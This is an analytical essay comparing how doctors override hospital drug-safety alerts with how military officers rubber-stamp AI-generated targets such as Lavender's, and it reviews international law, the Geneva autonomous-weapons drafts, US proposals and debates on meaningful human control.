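When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software checks it against a drug database and the patient's record for problems such as allergies, duplicate prescriptions and drugs that interact badly. If it finds one, a warning interrupts the doctor until she responds. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the warning screen at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. Clicking "Erase Order" accepted the warning and cancelled the prescription, while clicking "Override" closed the window and let the prescription through. Warnings about a fatal allergy and a harmless duplicate appeared in the same font and colour.

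A doctor who overrides a hospital alert therefore goes ahead with her own decision, whereas an officer in a targeting cell who rejects a recommendation stops the machine's proposal.

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many warnings that they ignore even the important ones. Doctors at a Rotterdam hospital admitted to van der Sijs, a project leader for the hospital's new ordering system, that they often overrode warnings without reading them. She spent the next several years studying why and published the results in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009).

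### Two decades of high override rates

That book includes a 2006 review of 17 papers, in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. The rate depended on the type of warning. In one teaching hospital, doctors overrode 27% of the warnings about serious overdoses but 85% of those about serious drug interactions. In another, the share of allergy warnings that doctors overrode rose from about 50% to 75% over five years.

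The range has hardly changed since the 2006 review. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of them newer than the papers in the 2006 review, and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, cites a large health system where warnings interrupted staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their time, or less than five seconds per warning.

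The best evidence on speed comes from a hospital campus in Singapore, which in March 2017 introduced a warning about urinary catheters left in long enough to risk infection. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, analysed the logs up to December 2018. The 1,152 doctors in the logs received 66,049 of these warnings and dismissed 91.2% of them. They dismissed 72.5% of all the warnings in under three seconds and 13% in under one. Doctors took an average of 5.9 seconds on their first warning and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth. Interns and senior specialists behaved similarly.

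Some of this speed is harmless, because nobody needs to read the same text 60 times. A dismissed warning also came back whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, so each patient triggered more than 30 warnings on average. A doctor who had opened the record to check a blood test had good reason to close the warning. But doctors who had dismissed more warnings in the past were more likely to dismiss the next one, even after the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. A doctor who closes a warning in under a second can't have considered whether the patient still needs the catheter.

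### When dismissing 95 warnings in 100 is right

Suppose a doctor receives 100 warnings, of which five matter, and overrides 95. She may have done the job perfectly or missed everything important:

| | Attentive doctor | Inattentive doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Important warnings accepted, out of 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pointless warnings dismissed, out of 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Override rate | 95% | 95% |

The attentive doctor scores 1 on the measure *c* − *f* and the inattentive one scores just below zero, although both override alerts at the same rate.

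Real warnings can be nearly as unhelpful as false ones. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one interaction alert in eleven justified doing anything before the patient's next regular visit. Doctors were already dealing with the rest, or the interaction did not matter for that patient. A doctor could therefore have overridden 91% of these alerts without making a mistake.

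Researchers have pharmacists or doctors examine patients' records to judge whether overrides were appropriate. Across the studies in the review by Poly and colleagues, between 29% and 100% of overrides were judged appropriate. The type of warning explains much of the spread, as two studies by Nanji and colleagues in that review show. Among hospital patients, 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, compared with 62% for drug interactions. In outpatient clinics, doctors overrode 78% of warnings about kidney function and 77% of allergy warnings, but only 12% of the kidney overrides were appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would see little difference between these two types of warning.

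"Appropriate" means only that the experts judged it acceptable to ignore the warning, so the label can apply even when a doctor clicked past the warning without reading it. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons doctors gave, and the studies could count it as acceptable.

Harm from overrides is real but fairly rare. In three studies that van der Sijs and her co-authors reviewed, adverse events followed between 2.3% and 6% of overridden warnings. In the two that assessed preventability, preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. However, all five studies in the 2020 review that examined harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides. An October 2026 review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, advises managers not to rely on a single override rate, because an override is not "a direct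 synonym for fatigue, inattention, or unsafe care".

### Why the doctor says no and the officer says yes

A hospital drug warning appears after the doctor has already chosen a drug. The doctor can override it with a click, but accepting it means finding another drug and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. A targeting officer starts from the machine's choice rather than their own. Approving that choice finishes the task, while rejecting it means finding a reason and then another target.

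| | Doctor with a drug warning | Officer with a recommended target |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest response | Override the machine | Approve the machine's choice |
| Override rate if nobody checks anything | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| Error that gets through | A harmful prescription | A strike on the wrong target |

On this explanation, the same inattention produces a very high override rate in the hospital and a very low one in the targeting cell. Two findings support it. First, clinicians readily follow a machine when they see its answer before giving their own. In the study of heart readings cited in *Black Box Warning*, they accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. Second, doctors override warnings less often when overriding takes more effort. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a warning that doctors could hardly bypass, which appeared when they prescribed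 a common blood thinner with an antibiotic that interacts with it. According to Penn Medicine, doctors gave up the second drug after 57% of these warnings, compared with 13.5% of ordinary ones.

The machine's accuracy offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on effort. In the study of older patients, about 9% of interaction warnings were worth acting on, so a doctor who dismissed every warning would be right about 91% of the time. In the Israeli army's own sample, about 90% of Lavender's names were correct, so an officer who approved every name would be right about as often. Both could defend the habit as a sensible response to the machine's record, but they would miss every case that the check exists to find.

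Effort and accuracy probably both matter, but no study appears to have separated their effects by giving the same people both kinds of task. Approval is also not inevitable, since the Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's study trusted software less than they trusted human officers.

Targeting software can also issue warnings, for example that a school stands near the target. Such a warning interrupts an officer who already wants to proceed, just as a drug warning interrupts a doctor. An overloaded officer might then approve every recommendation and dismiss every warning. Adding more warnings would make the system look safer but might not change her decisions.

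### How errors come to light, and whom they harm

A doctor has usually examined the patient or read his notes before the software issues a warning, so she can compare the warning with what she already knows. B., the Israeli officer who described the 20-second checks, knew only what the military's files contained about a man he had never met, so he had to look for something to compare the recommendation with.

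Other people can still catch the doctor's mistake. A pharmacist may query the prescription, a nurse may decline to give the drug, or a blood test may show a problem while the patient is still in the hospital. The feedback is imperfect, since most bad overrides do no visible harm and the doctor never learns of them. But the hospital can usually stop the drug once someone notices the mistake, whereas a bomb can't be called back after it lands.

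Hospitals and weapon supervision also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. If a doctor ignores a correct warning or follows a false one, the same patient suffers, so she has reason to care about both mistakes. An officer who approves a wrong target endangers strangers, often on the enemy's side, but rejecting a correct target may endanger soldiers she knows. Even a conscientious officer might therefore lean towards approval.

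Hospitals also let researchers use their logs, which is how researchers found that the doctors in Singapore took 2.4 seconds. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what doctors did after opening 616 less intrusive alerts and found that they went straight to the patient's record after a third of them. Researchers still have to interpret such logs. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who seemed to accept a warning later ordered the same drug again, so the researchers counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override. No armed force appears to have published comparable records for targeting.

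### Fewer warnings

The obvious remedy is to remove useless warnings. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee recruited staff volunteers to review them and, according to VUMC (2022), gave prizes to those who made the most difference. McCoy, Russo and colleagues report in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* that two rounds of review covered 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts and cut weekly appearances by more than 70,000, or 15%. Some alerts elsewhere were faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

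Removing warnings saves time, but it doesn't necessarily restore attention. When the Baltimore hospital stopped showing interaction warnings of intermediate severity, the share of prescriptions with any warning fell from 25.6% to 16%, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. But the published percentages imply that doctors cancelled fewer prescriptions after warnings, about 2,900 in the five months after the change compared with about 3,300 in the five months before it. Acceptance of allergy warnings fell slightly. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* acknowledges that doctors may have treated severe interaction warnings just as they had before. In that case, the acceptance rate rose only because the hospital had removed the warnings doctors accepted least often.

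Machine learning may be better at choosing which warnings to show. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, published in January 2026, a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the old one. The alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions. The summary does not make clear whether the last figure is a total, which would be a very large improvement, or a rate per alert, which would mean that the total number of changes fell to roughly a twelfth.

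Crude muting of alarms can remove the most important warnings. Many hospitals let staff mute alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study from June 2026, simulated this and found that the model then did little better than chance at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off early false alarms, and muting those also silenced the useful alarms that came later.

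A targeting cell could do the equivalent of removing useless warnings by raising the rating threshold, so that fewer doubtful targets are recommended. Reviewers would have more time for each name, and the cell, unlike a hospital, would not be switching off a safety check. However, commanders who want more targets can lower the threshold again, and reviewers may check a more accurate list less carefully.

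### Ranking by severity and forced stops

Hospitals can also reserve interruptions for the most dangerous cases. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same drug interaction checks. One ranked its warnings by severity and the other showed them all in the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. They accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the first and 34% at the second.

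The 100% is weak evidence about attention, because the first hospital used "hard stops" for those warnings, which blocked the prescription. The result for moderately severe warnings, 29% against 10%, is more encouraging, though the two hospitals may have differed in other ways. In Rotterdam, van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to the text of warnings and found that doctors were better informed but overrode more warnings. A label alone evidently doesn't make people comply, though the extra overrides could be an improvement if doctors used the label to dismiss trivial warnings faster.

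Ranking alerts could also work for targeting if the ranks measured doubt and possible harm to civilians. Ranking by the target's military value would put pressure on reviewers to approve, since the people commanders most wanted to strike would get the most urgent label. The ranking would also have to use evidence other than the software's own score. If a militant has given his phone to his brother, the software may give the brother a very high score, and an officer who sees a "low doubt" label would be more likely to skip the check that could save the brother's life.

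Hard stops work, but they can also block the right decision. The review board at the University of Pennsylvania ended the trial there after six months because four patients received a drug later than they should have, although none was harmed. In targeting, a similar delay would usually let a suspected militant leave the building before the strike. A delay is much more dangerous when troops are under fire or a missile is on its way. Hard stops therefore seem better suited to planned strikes, for example when an officer has no recent evidence of who is in a house, than to missile defence, where they are a poor fit.

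### Checking the checkers

At a large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 warnings about very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021, and pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that the pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of their reviews, and doctors accepted 79% of those recommendations. Pharmacists therefore reviewed about 40 overrides for each prescription changed. The reviews may still be worthwhile, because the doctors had already decided to proceed despite warnings about very severe interactions.

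Pharmacists examine overrides because a hospital's dangerous errors are concentrated among them. A targeting cell would have to examine approvals instead. If it copied the hospital procedure and reviewed only rejected recommendations, it would find militants whom officers had wrongly spared but miss any civilians they had wrongly approved as targets. To prevent mistakes, it would also have to review approvals before the strike, whereas a pharmacist can often stop a drug after the first dose.

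A more ambitious change would let the person make a judgment before the software does. In Nairobi, a chain of clinics uses AI Consult, a language model that reads a clinician's notes as she completes each part of the record. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice she can ignore, and a red one opens a warning she has to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to independent doctors who read the notes. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

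Clinicians had to ask an earlier version of the software for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. In early tests of the new version, red warnings appeared too often because the software required fuller medical histories than clinicians could realistically write, so the clinics made it more lenient. During the study, the share of visits that started with a red warning then fell from 45% to 35%. This may be because clinicians learned to avoid the errors, or partly because they learned to write notes that didn't trigger warnings.

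Better decisions may not be enough to change outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested a generative AI tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in Kenya between April and July 2025. Clinicians' decisions and notes improved, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

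A targeting cell could copy this arrangement by having an analyst build the case for a target and then using software to search for reasons against it, such as signs that someone else has the phone or that a family is at home. The officers who checked Lavender's names often had no evidence of their own, but this analyst would have some to compare with the software's warnings. She might still dismiss the warnings, as doctors do, so the most serious ones would need to block the strike until a second person reviewed it. The procedure would also be slow, and armed forces adopted targeting software largely for speed. They could limit the procedure to planned strikes on homes, where a wrong name is likely to kill a whole family and an extra hour of checking may do little harm.

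## What do law and policy require of the person who approves?

Anyone who decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. This duty comes from a 1977 treaty and from customary international law, so it applies even to states that never joined the treaty. It doesn't specify how long verification must take or how many sources it must use. Lawyers disagree about whether an officer who only confirms a machine's output has met the duty. Diplomats and members of Congress have drafted more specific rules, but these are not in force.

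### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. They must also refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer whose approval releases a strike is deciding upon it, so these duties apply to her even if analysts and a computer program worked on the file before she saw it.

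The article also matters to a supervisor on the loop, because it requires an attack to stop "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military. This rule works for a pilot who sees children in the yard, but it helps less when an automatic defence system has mislabelled an airliner, because nothing on the operator's screen shows the mistake. In that case, the useful precautions come earlier, when commanders decide where and when to switch on automatic mode.

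When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Troops under fire may therefore check less than planners who have two days. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal called the obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". It also said commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets.

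Courts and military lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, regardless of what turned out to be true later. In 2003 judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal applied a similar test to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, they asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. This standard protects honest mistakes. An officer who bombs a house because two independent sources wrongly placed a rocket store there has probably not broken the law, but the defence is much weaker if the officer never opened a file that would have exposed the mistake.

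Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Almost every target involves some doubt, but neither the article nor the standard gives a percentage, and states have not agreed how much doubt is too much.

### Can someone who only confirms a machine's output meet the duty?

Some lawyers look at the whole process rather than the person who gives final approval. Michael Schmitt, the West Point scholar, and Jeffrey Thurnher, an army lawyer, argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the law of war does not ban a weapon merely because a person does not take part in every engagement. If the law allows a weapon to fire without a human check in some circumstances, it can hardly require a full human check of every recommendation. An officer could then rely on software much as she relies on radar, if someone has tested it for the job and no better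 check was feasible.

The opposing argument is that the duty belongs to people. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Geneva-based group of government experts on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), describes the law of war as imposing obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". On this view, software can help an officer verify a target, but she still needs some reason of her own to believe that the target is military. The Israeli military's stated rules, which call for an independent examination of each target, are close to this position.

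The two views may lead to the same result in the case of Lavender, which is the best documented. A commander who approved its names knowing that about one in ten was wrong could defend the approvals only if no better check was feasible. The target centre's staff numbers suggest that a better check was feasible, but the army could answer that it had too few Arabic speakers or too little time just before the strikes. A court would need staffing records to decide.

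A reasonable commander would also consider how the software usually goes wrong. If most of its errors happen because a militant has handed his phone to another man, listening for a male voice is a poor way to verify the target. Approving the software's output without a further check is easier to defend on a warship when a fast object is approaching over empty sea and the crew checked the civilian flight paths beforehand. This can be lawful, but only earlier checks or the lack of any better option can justify it.

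Commanders' decisions also affect what is feasible. An officer with 600 names to approve in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each, so a half-hour review is not feasible for her. But Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, so her workload may excuse her without excusing the person who assigned it.

### States outside the protocol

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel, the two countries with the best-known targeting software, are not. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are also not parties.

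States that have not joined Additional Protocol I must still verify targets, because customary law contains much the same duty. Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) included verification in its 2005 study of those rules. Israel and the United States both accept that they must take feasible precautions. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders have had to presume since July 2023 that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. Customary law also matters for states that have joined the protocol, because the protocol mainly covers wars between states and many recent wars have been against armed groups.

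Without a treaty, states can more easily dispute the details. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the Geneva experts in September 2026 that it could accept their text, but not as proof of what customary law requires. Türkiye added that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

### Who is responsible when the approval was nominal?

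The state is the easiest to hold responsible in principle. Under the protocol, a party to a war is responsible for everything its armed forces do and owes compensation for violations, even if no one can identify a guilty officer. In practice, victims seldom find a court that can order the state to pay.

Criminal cases against individuals are harder because the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. The court can convict someone of intentionally directing attacks against civilians, but an officer who believed the name on her screen belonged to a militant did not intend to attack a civilian, however little she checked. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough in Galić's case. Under that reasoning, an officer who knew the check was worthless and approved anyway would be at greater risk of conviction. National military law can also punish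 dereliction of duty without proof of a war crime.

Superiors can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But this rule is hard to apply if the approving officer committed no crime because she lacked intent. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander who ordered the 20-second checks was himself responsible as a planner of the attacks.

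Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, expects blame for a failure to fall on the person nearest the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She argues that public accounts of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls and the automation had contributed to them. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 fits the pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

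In a targeting cell, the approving officer's signature shows that a person made the decision. Other people may have chosen the rating threshold, the number of targets and the evidence on her screen. She still deserves some of the blame if she had the time and evidence to catch a mistake and did not look. Elish's argument is more useful for predicting who will be blamed than for deciding who deserves it.

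Military cases do not always follow her prediction. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the tribunal's review committee concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to prosecute senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody faced trial. When every reviewer relies on someone else, blame can fall on no one instead of on one person.

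The Geneva draft addresses only part of this. It keeps states and individuals responsible "at all times" for their decisions about autonomous weapons, and asks states to provide understandable screens, instructions and training. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the experts that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. A rule that makes an officer responsible without giving her time or evidence would come close to writing Elish's crumple zone into law, because she would take the blame for a system she could barely control.

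### What the Geneva draft asks for

The experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 they drafted "elements" for a possible agreement. According to the version of December 2025, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep autonomous weapons within the law. States should secure it through measures such as these:

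- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time

The draft has one line on automation bias, under which states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It includes no method for doing so and no way to tell whether a measure has worked, and the remedies researchers have tried in experiments achieved little.

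The draft's narrow scope is a larger problem for anyone worried about nominal approval. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". That definition excludes software that recommends a house as a target to an officer, who then approves an ordinary air strike. The July 2024 draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported this clause as a way to close loopholes. The December 2025 version no longer contained the clause, which probably would not have covered a separate targeting program anyway because it applied to weapons.

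The chair revised the text again on 3 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, he explains that he removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations would not accept the word "shall". He also changed a passage on understanding because it is difficult to ensure that people actually understand something. The new wording required only that they be able to understand, which is a very different requirement for an officer with a few seconds per target.

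Delegates also argued about the order of the words "human", "judgment" and "control". By the end of the session, the phrase under discussion had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both nouns, presumably because "control" on its own might include control by software. In another United Nations transcript, Greece says it preferred the older wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The word "meaningful" does not appear in the December draft. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event at the session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

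The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticised the report for not reflecting all the progress that states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted negotiations, with stricter rules. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time. These limits would spare the supervisor some of the hardest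 judgments, such as deciding within seconds whether a man is surrendering.

### The November 2026 review conference

Support for a treaty had grown before the parties met in Geneva on 16 November. In September 2025, 42 countries made a statement accepting the draft as a basis for negotiations, and the number had grown to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that a Peruvian ambassador then proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' count of supporting states had reached 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

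The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The planned protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around 2 a.m. the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By 3:30 both phrases were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

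Drafting of rules on autonomous weapons will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Türkiye had said in September that the experts' work should not even be a step towards such a treaty, and preferred a document recording where states agree.

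ICRC (2026) regretted that the outcome did not include a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, concluded that serious states will have to pursue one elsewhere. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate "a significant step forward". The Swiss view has some merit, because the experts were previously asked only to formulate elements and can now draft an instrument. But Russia, the United States or any other party can still block a binding text in 2028.

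### Proposals in Washington

A bill in the US Congress addresses the work of a targeting cell more directly than the Geneva draft does. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. It would exempt missile defence.

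The general requirement is loose. Because of the "or", a supervisor on the loop who can only veto an attack might satisfy it. The rule on targets is stronger, since it would require corroboration even if the commander trusted the software. It would have prohibited attacks based only on a program's output, such as those a soldier described in the Gaza division. Its effect would depend on what counts as a source. Location data from the phone that the software tracked and an officer's check for a male voice might both qualify, because neither comes from AI. The rule would work much better if the second source had to be independent of the data that the software used.

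Axios reported that the annual defence policy bill was supporters' best chance of passing such limits. Neither the act nor a similar clause in the defence authorisation act for 2027 appears to have become law by early December 2026, so Directive 3000.09 remains the main American policy. Witnesses at the September 2026 hearing doubted that approval is enough to secure control, and a law that required only approval would not address their concern.

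AI companies can also set conditions. Axios reports that the Pentagon's use of AI in the early 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, caused tension with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the company's red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A red line on autonomous weapons could keep a model out of weapons that fire without a person involved. It would not necessarily restrict a targeting cell in which an officer approves every recommendation within seconds, because the officer is formally in the loop.

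### Minutes, caseloads and tests

None of these rules or proposals sets a minimum review time, limits a reviewer's caseload or requires a test of how well reviewers catch mistakes.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Closest it comes to a measurable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Binding on parties, with a similar duty in customary law | "Everything feasible", which depends on the circumstances |
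| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Legal force undecided | A limit on how many engagements a weapon carries out by itself, with the number left to states |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Bill | One non-AI source for each AI-generated target, for five years |

Directive 3000.09 sets none of the three either. The Geneva draft calls for states to test weapons in realistic conditions and to train the people who use them, but not to test whether those people would reject a wrong target. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the only proposal that specifies a number of seconds, a minimum of five.

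A fixed minimum review time of, say, five minutes per target would be far too long for missile defence and possibly too short for a house full of people, and officers could let the time pass without opening the file. States may prefer a flexible standard because it is hard to prove that they have broken it. Testing whether reviewers catch wrong targets would avoid the problem with a fixed time, because commanders could decide how long reviewers need.

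European civilian law is somewhat more specific. When software identifies a person from a distance by face or another bodily feature, the EU's AI Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. It also requires designers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. The Act exempts military systems. Its two-person rule sets no minimum time for checking a match and does not require testing whether either person would notice a wrong one.

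## Is a quick approval always a failure of control?

A commander can approve a strike in seconds and still control it if other people have examined that target and their findings still hold. If nobody else has examined it, the quick approval is nominal. Most writers on human control could accept this, but they disagree about how far earlier work can replace a final check, especially when a weapon spends hours searching for its own targets.

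### Control before the final click

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives the fullest account of this earlier work. Ekelhof took part in targeting courses, observed exercises and talked to more than fifty military practitioners. She describes NATO's six-phase process for planned strikes. Before it begins, the alliance's political council decides what kinds of target its forces may attack. The commander then sets objectives, analysts develop targets, and specialists match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves the final list. Only in the fifth phase does a unit plan and carry out each attack, and staff then assess the results.

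People make many of the important judgments in the second phase, when they develop targets. Analysts may need months to work out how an enemy's air defences or fuel supply fit together. Staff check that the intelligence is correct and an attack would be lawful, and consider what would happen if they left the target alone. Several staffs review each target before it goes to a board that includes legal and political advisers. The commander can still reject it or suspend it for lack of intelligence. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that 85 to 90% of targeting is intelligence work. Timing only the commander's final decision would miss nearly all of this work.

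Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, goes further and argues that a person is always in the loop, because people design autonomous weapons, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. If a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, he would count that as enough human judgment to launch the weapon, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. He wants staffs to complete a checklist that limits the weapon's flight path, its search area and how long it may operate without human contact. His precedents include the Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American Cold War seabed mine that ignored surface ships and launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine.

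The claim that a person is always in the loop is too broad. People also built Lavender, set its rating threshold and told officers to use it, so by this standard the 20-second checks in Gaza were under human control. The argument helps identify who is responsible for an attack, but it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed a wrong target. The checklist is more useful because it limits what can go wrong after launch.

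Ekelhof also qualifies the case for quick approvals. She warns that software can shape the target list by selecting and labelling the data that analysts see, and that each decision in the chain limits the later ones. She was describing NATO practice in 2018, when the Pentagon's Project Maven was starting to automate the analysis of drone video. If software now does most of the finding, labelling and ranking, the weeks of human work that justified a quick approval may no longer take place.

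### When a person makes the result worse

Adding a person can also do harm. Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that the decision to include a person should depend on whether the system works better with or without one. Her examples include ship defences that must react faster than people can, and groups of hundreds of drones that change course as they exchange information.

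A person can be good at spotting errors and still make the overall result worse. Suppose a ship's defences identify 1,000 objects as missiles, but ten of them are aircraft. The operator stops six of the ten wrong engagements but also about 50 of the 990 right ones. Her *c* − *f* is 0.55, so she is clearly telling aircraft from missiles, but she has saved six aircraft and let about 50 missiles through. Whether her veto improves the overall result depends on who was in the aircraft and what the missiles would have hit.

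Jovana Davidovic also argues that human control can be an illusion. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators reject correct advice, the developers change the screen or the training until the operators accept it. She imagines testers who distrust a correct identification because the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. Once the developers remove the misleading information, the testers rely on the software more and get more answers right. But if a later target is next to a real school bus, the operator may no longer have the one clue that would have made her stop.

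These examples are hypothetical, and Davidovic gives no measurements. They are a good reason to drop an approval that adds nothing, but they don't show how often approvals add nothing.

She also compares an operator who attacks a man in enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher towards a base, with a defence system programmed to attack anyone who fits that description. She sees no moral difference if the information is equally good. That condition is hard to meet, because an operator watching the man may see him drop the launcher and raise his hands, but the system will respond to this only if somebody thought to include surrender in the description.

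### The case against the "wider loop"

The Dutch government has defended the "wider loop" view that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, consider this too permissive. They accept that it has some use for known targets that planners can map with reasonable certainty. For targets that turn up during an operation, they call it "largely unhelpful", since planners can't examine what nobody has found yet. Ekelhof sets aside the special problems that autonomous technology raises for such targets.

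The main example is a newer version of the Harpy drone, which can search an area for radars for up to nine hours. Planners may correctly establish that every radar in the area is on uninhabited land. If the enemy then drives a mobile radar up to a school, their assessment no longer describes the target, however careful it was.

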